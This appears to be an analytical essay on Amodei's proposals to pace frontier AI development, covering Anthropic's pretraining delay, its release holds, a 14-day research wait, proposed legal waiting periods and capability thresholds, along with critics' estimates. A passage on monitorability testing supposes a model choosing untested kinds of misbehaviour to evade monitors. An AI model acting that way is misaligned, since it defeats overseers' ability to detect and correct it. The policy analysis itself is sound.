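In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. He still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

The main step was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, no particular incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic itself will judge whether progress is satisfactory.

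The six weeks can't produce evidence about how the next model behaves, because it doesn't exist yet, but Anthropic can use the time to improve the staffing and security around it. Scripps News reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computing systems that better protect a model's weights from theft. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That number measures work done, and many problems could remain. If a second team searched independently, the overlap between the two teams' findings would be better evidence of how many are left.

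Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can check neither the original date nor the new one. It notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, of a delay of more than a month. It treats this as a reason to believe that some date really changed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check the dates, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that developers are giving such evaluators the full access they promised, partly because developers also want to protect their intellectual property.

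Anthropic has also held back new frontier models from general release. Freedom Bunker reports that the hold will last until the company is better at flagging misuse, while Tech Trenches says it covers only some newer models. Of the company's measures, this one most directly targets gaps in the record of misuse. If Anthropic detected half of misuse instead of a tenth, a record with no detected misuse would support an upper bound on misuse five times lower. The company could measure the improvement within a few weeks by planting harmless test operations in its traffic. If it announced in advance what share it must detect before ending the hold, outsiders could judge whether the hold had ended for the stated reason.

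A third measure has a fixed end date. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

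In 14 days, staff can observe thousands of short tasks, but few long ones in sequence. If a research task takes an agent three days, they can watch it finish only four in a row, and they learn little about habits that develop over months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer badly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI starts improving itself in earnest, six more generations of Claude would reach the capabilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months for the whole process.

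*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a somewhat more favorable assessment. Using his group's model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this last figure, and that his estimates for the waiting periods are highly uncertain.

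A short wait may also be worth trying before anyone can justify its length. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that research on AI risks could take decades to mature, so companies should adopt rough practices early and improve them as they learn. He suggests judging such practices by how often companies revise them and whether the companies resolve the open questions they list. By that standard, the 14-day wait will have been useful if Anthropic reports what its staff found during it and changes its length accordingly.

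### Waiting by law

Amodei proposes that the law require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, for example if it found the model dangerous. Otherwise the wait would end automatically, without anyone having to find the model safe.

Amodei's wording of the rule restricts only research use, so a developer could sell the model during the wait. Reports of misuse would then start to arrive, but with the hypothetical reporting delay, most reports of misuse from the first 90 days would still be missing when the wait ended. A developer that kept the model internal throughout would get none of these reports.

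Lifland estimates that such a wait, applied to every small improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He supports the wait but thinks it should be longer. A wait fixed in days also covers more progress when development speeds up. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a 60-day wait covers about as much improvement as a 120-day wait did a year earlier.

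Amodei's last principle replaces fixed dates with capability thresholds. Regulators would block the training or use of models above them unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and he proposes no values. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, makes a similar proposal. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote it, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want progress past successive thresholds to depend on demonstrated safeguards, with no date attached. They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first test would be of monitorability, or how reliably people can keep track of what a model is doing.

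Testers can gather much of the evidence for monitorability quickly. If they plant 600 cases of misbehaviour and the monitors miss none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share missed is 0.5%. This bound covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that testers can imitate, and a model trying to avoid detection might choose another kind. Still, the tests address a recent decline in monitorability, since GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

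Lifland opposes pacing AI in this way for now. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, since regulators could measure it. A safety-based threshold requires regulators to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over those judgements. He still thinks governments should have the power to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust the companies' own judgement.

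In another objection, quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure, and that nothing in it ensures good conduct by the officials who could shut a model down. This is a fair objection to any waiting period that ends when officials decide it should. A waiting period with a fixed end date doesn't depend on trusting them, but it ends on that date even if the tests have gone badly. A law could combine the two approaches, with a minimum wait, published criteria for ending it and a right of appeal.

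### The price of waiting

Delay keeps a better model from customers, including defenders who could use it to repair software. It also sets the developer back against competitors. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

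Investors' reactions are hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay, but index funds had to buy them that same day, as Tech Trenches notes.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The worry is that a less careful company will move ahead while a careful one waits. Once a careless rival has released a good enough model, a careful company's release does little to reduce misuse, because attackers will choose the least guarded model that meets their needs. The stronger reason to hurry is that customers who switch to the rival will help fund its next model, and the careful company will lose influence over the standards that others follow.

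If every company had to wait, none would lose ground to the others. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause that rival companies would join at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui thought agreement would be difficult. By late November OpenAI was complaining that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It published its own perplexity figures over time as a first step towards a common measure.

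A US law would not apply to developers in China. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if it delayed American progress by its full length, and the wait would recur with each major model. thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is longer than the lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.
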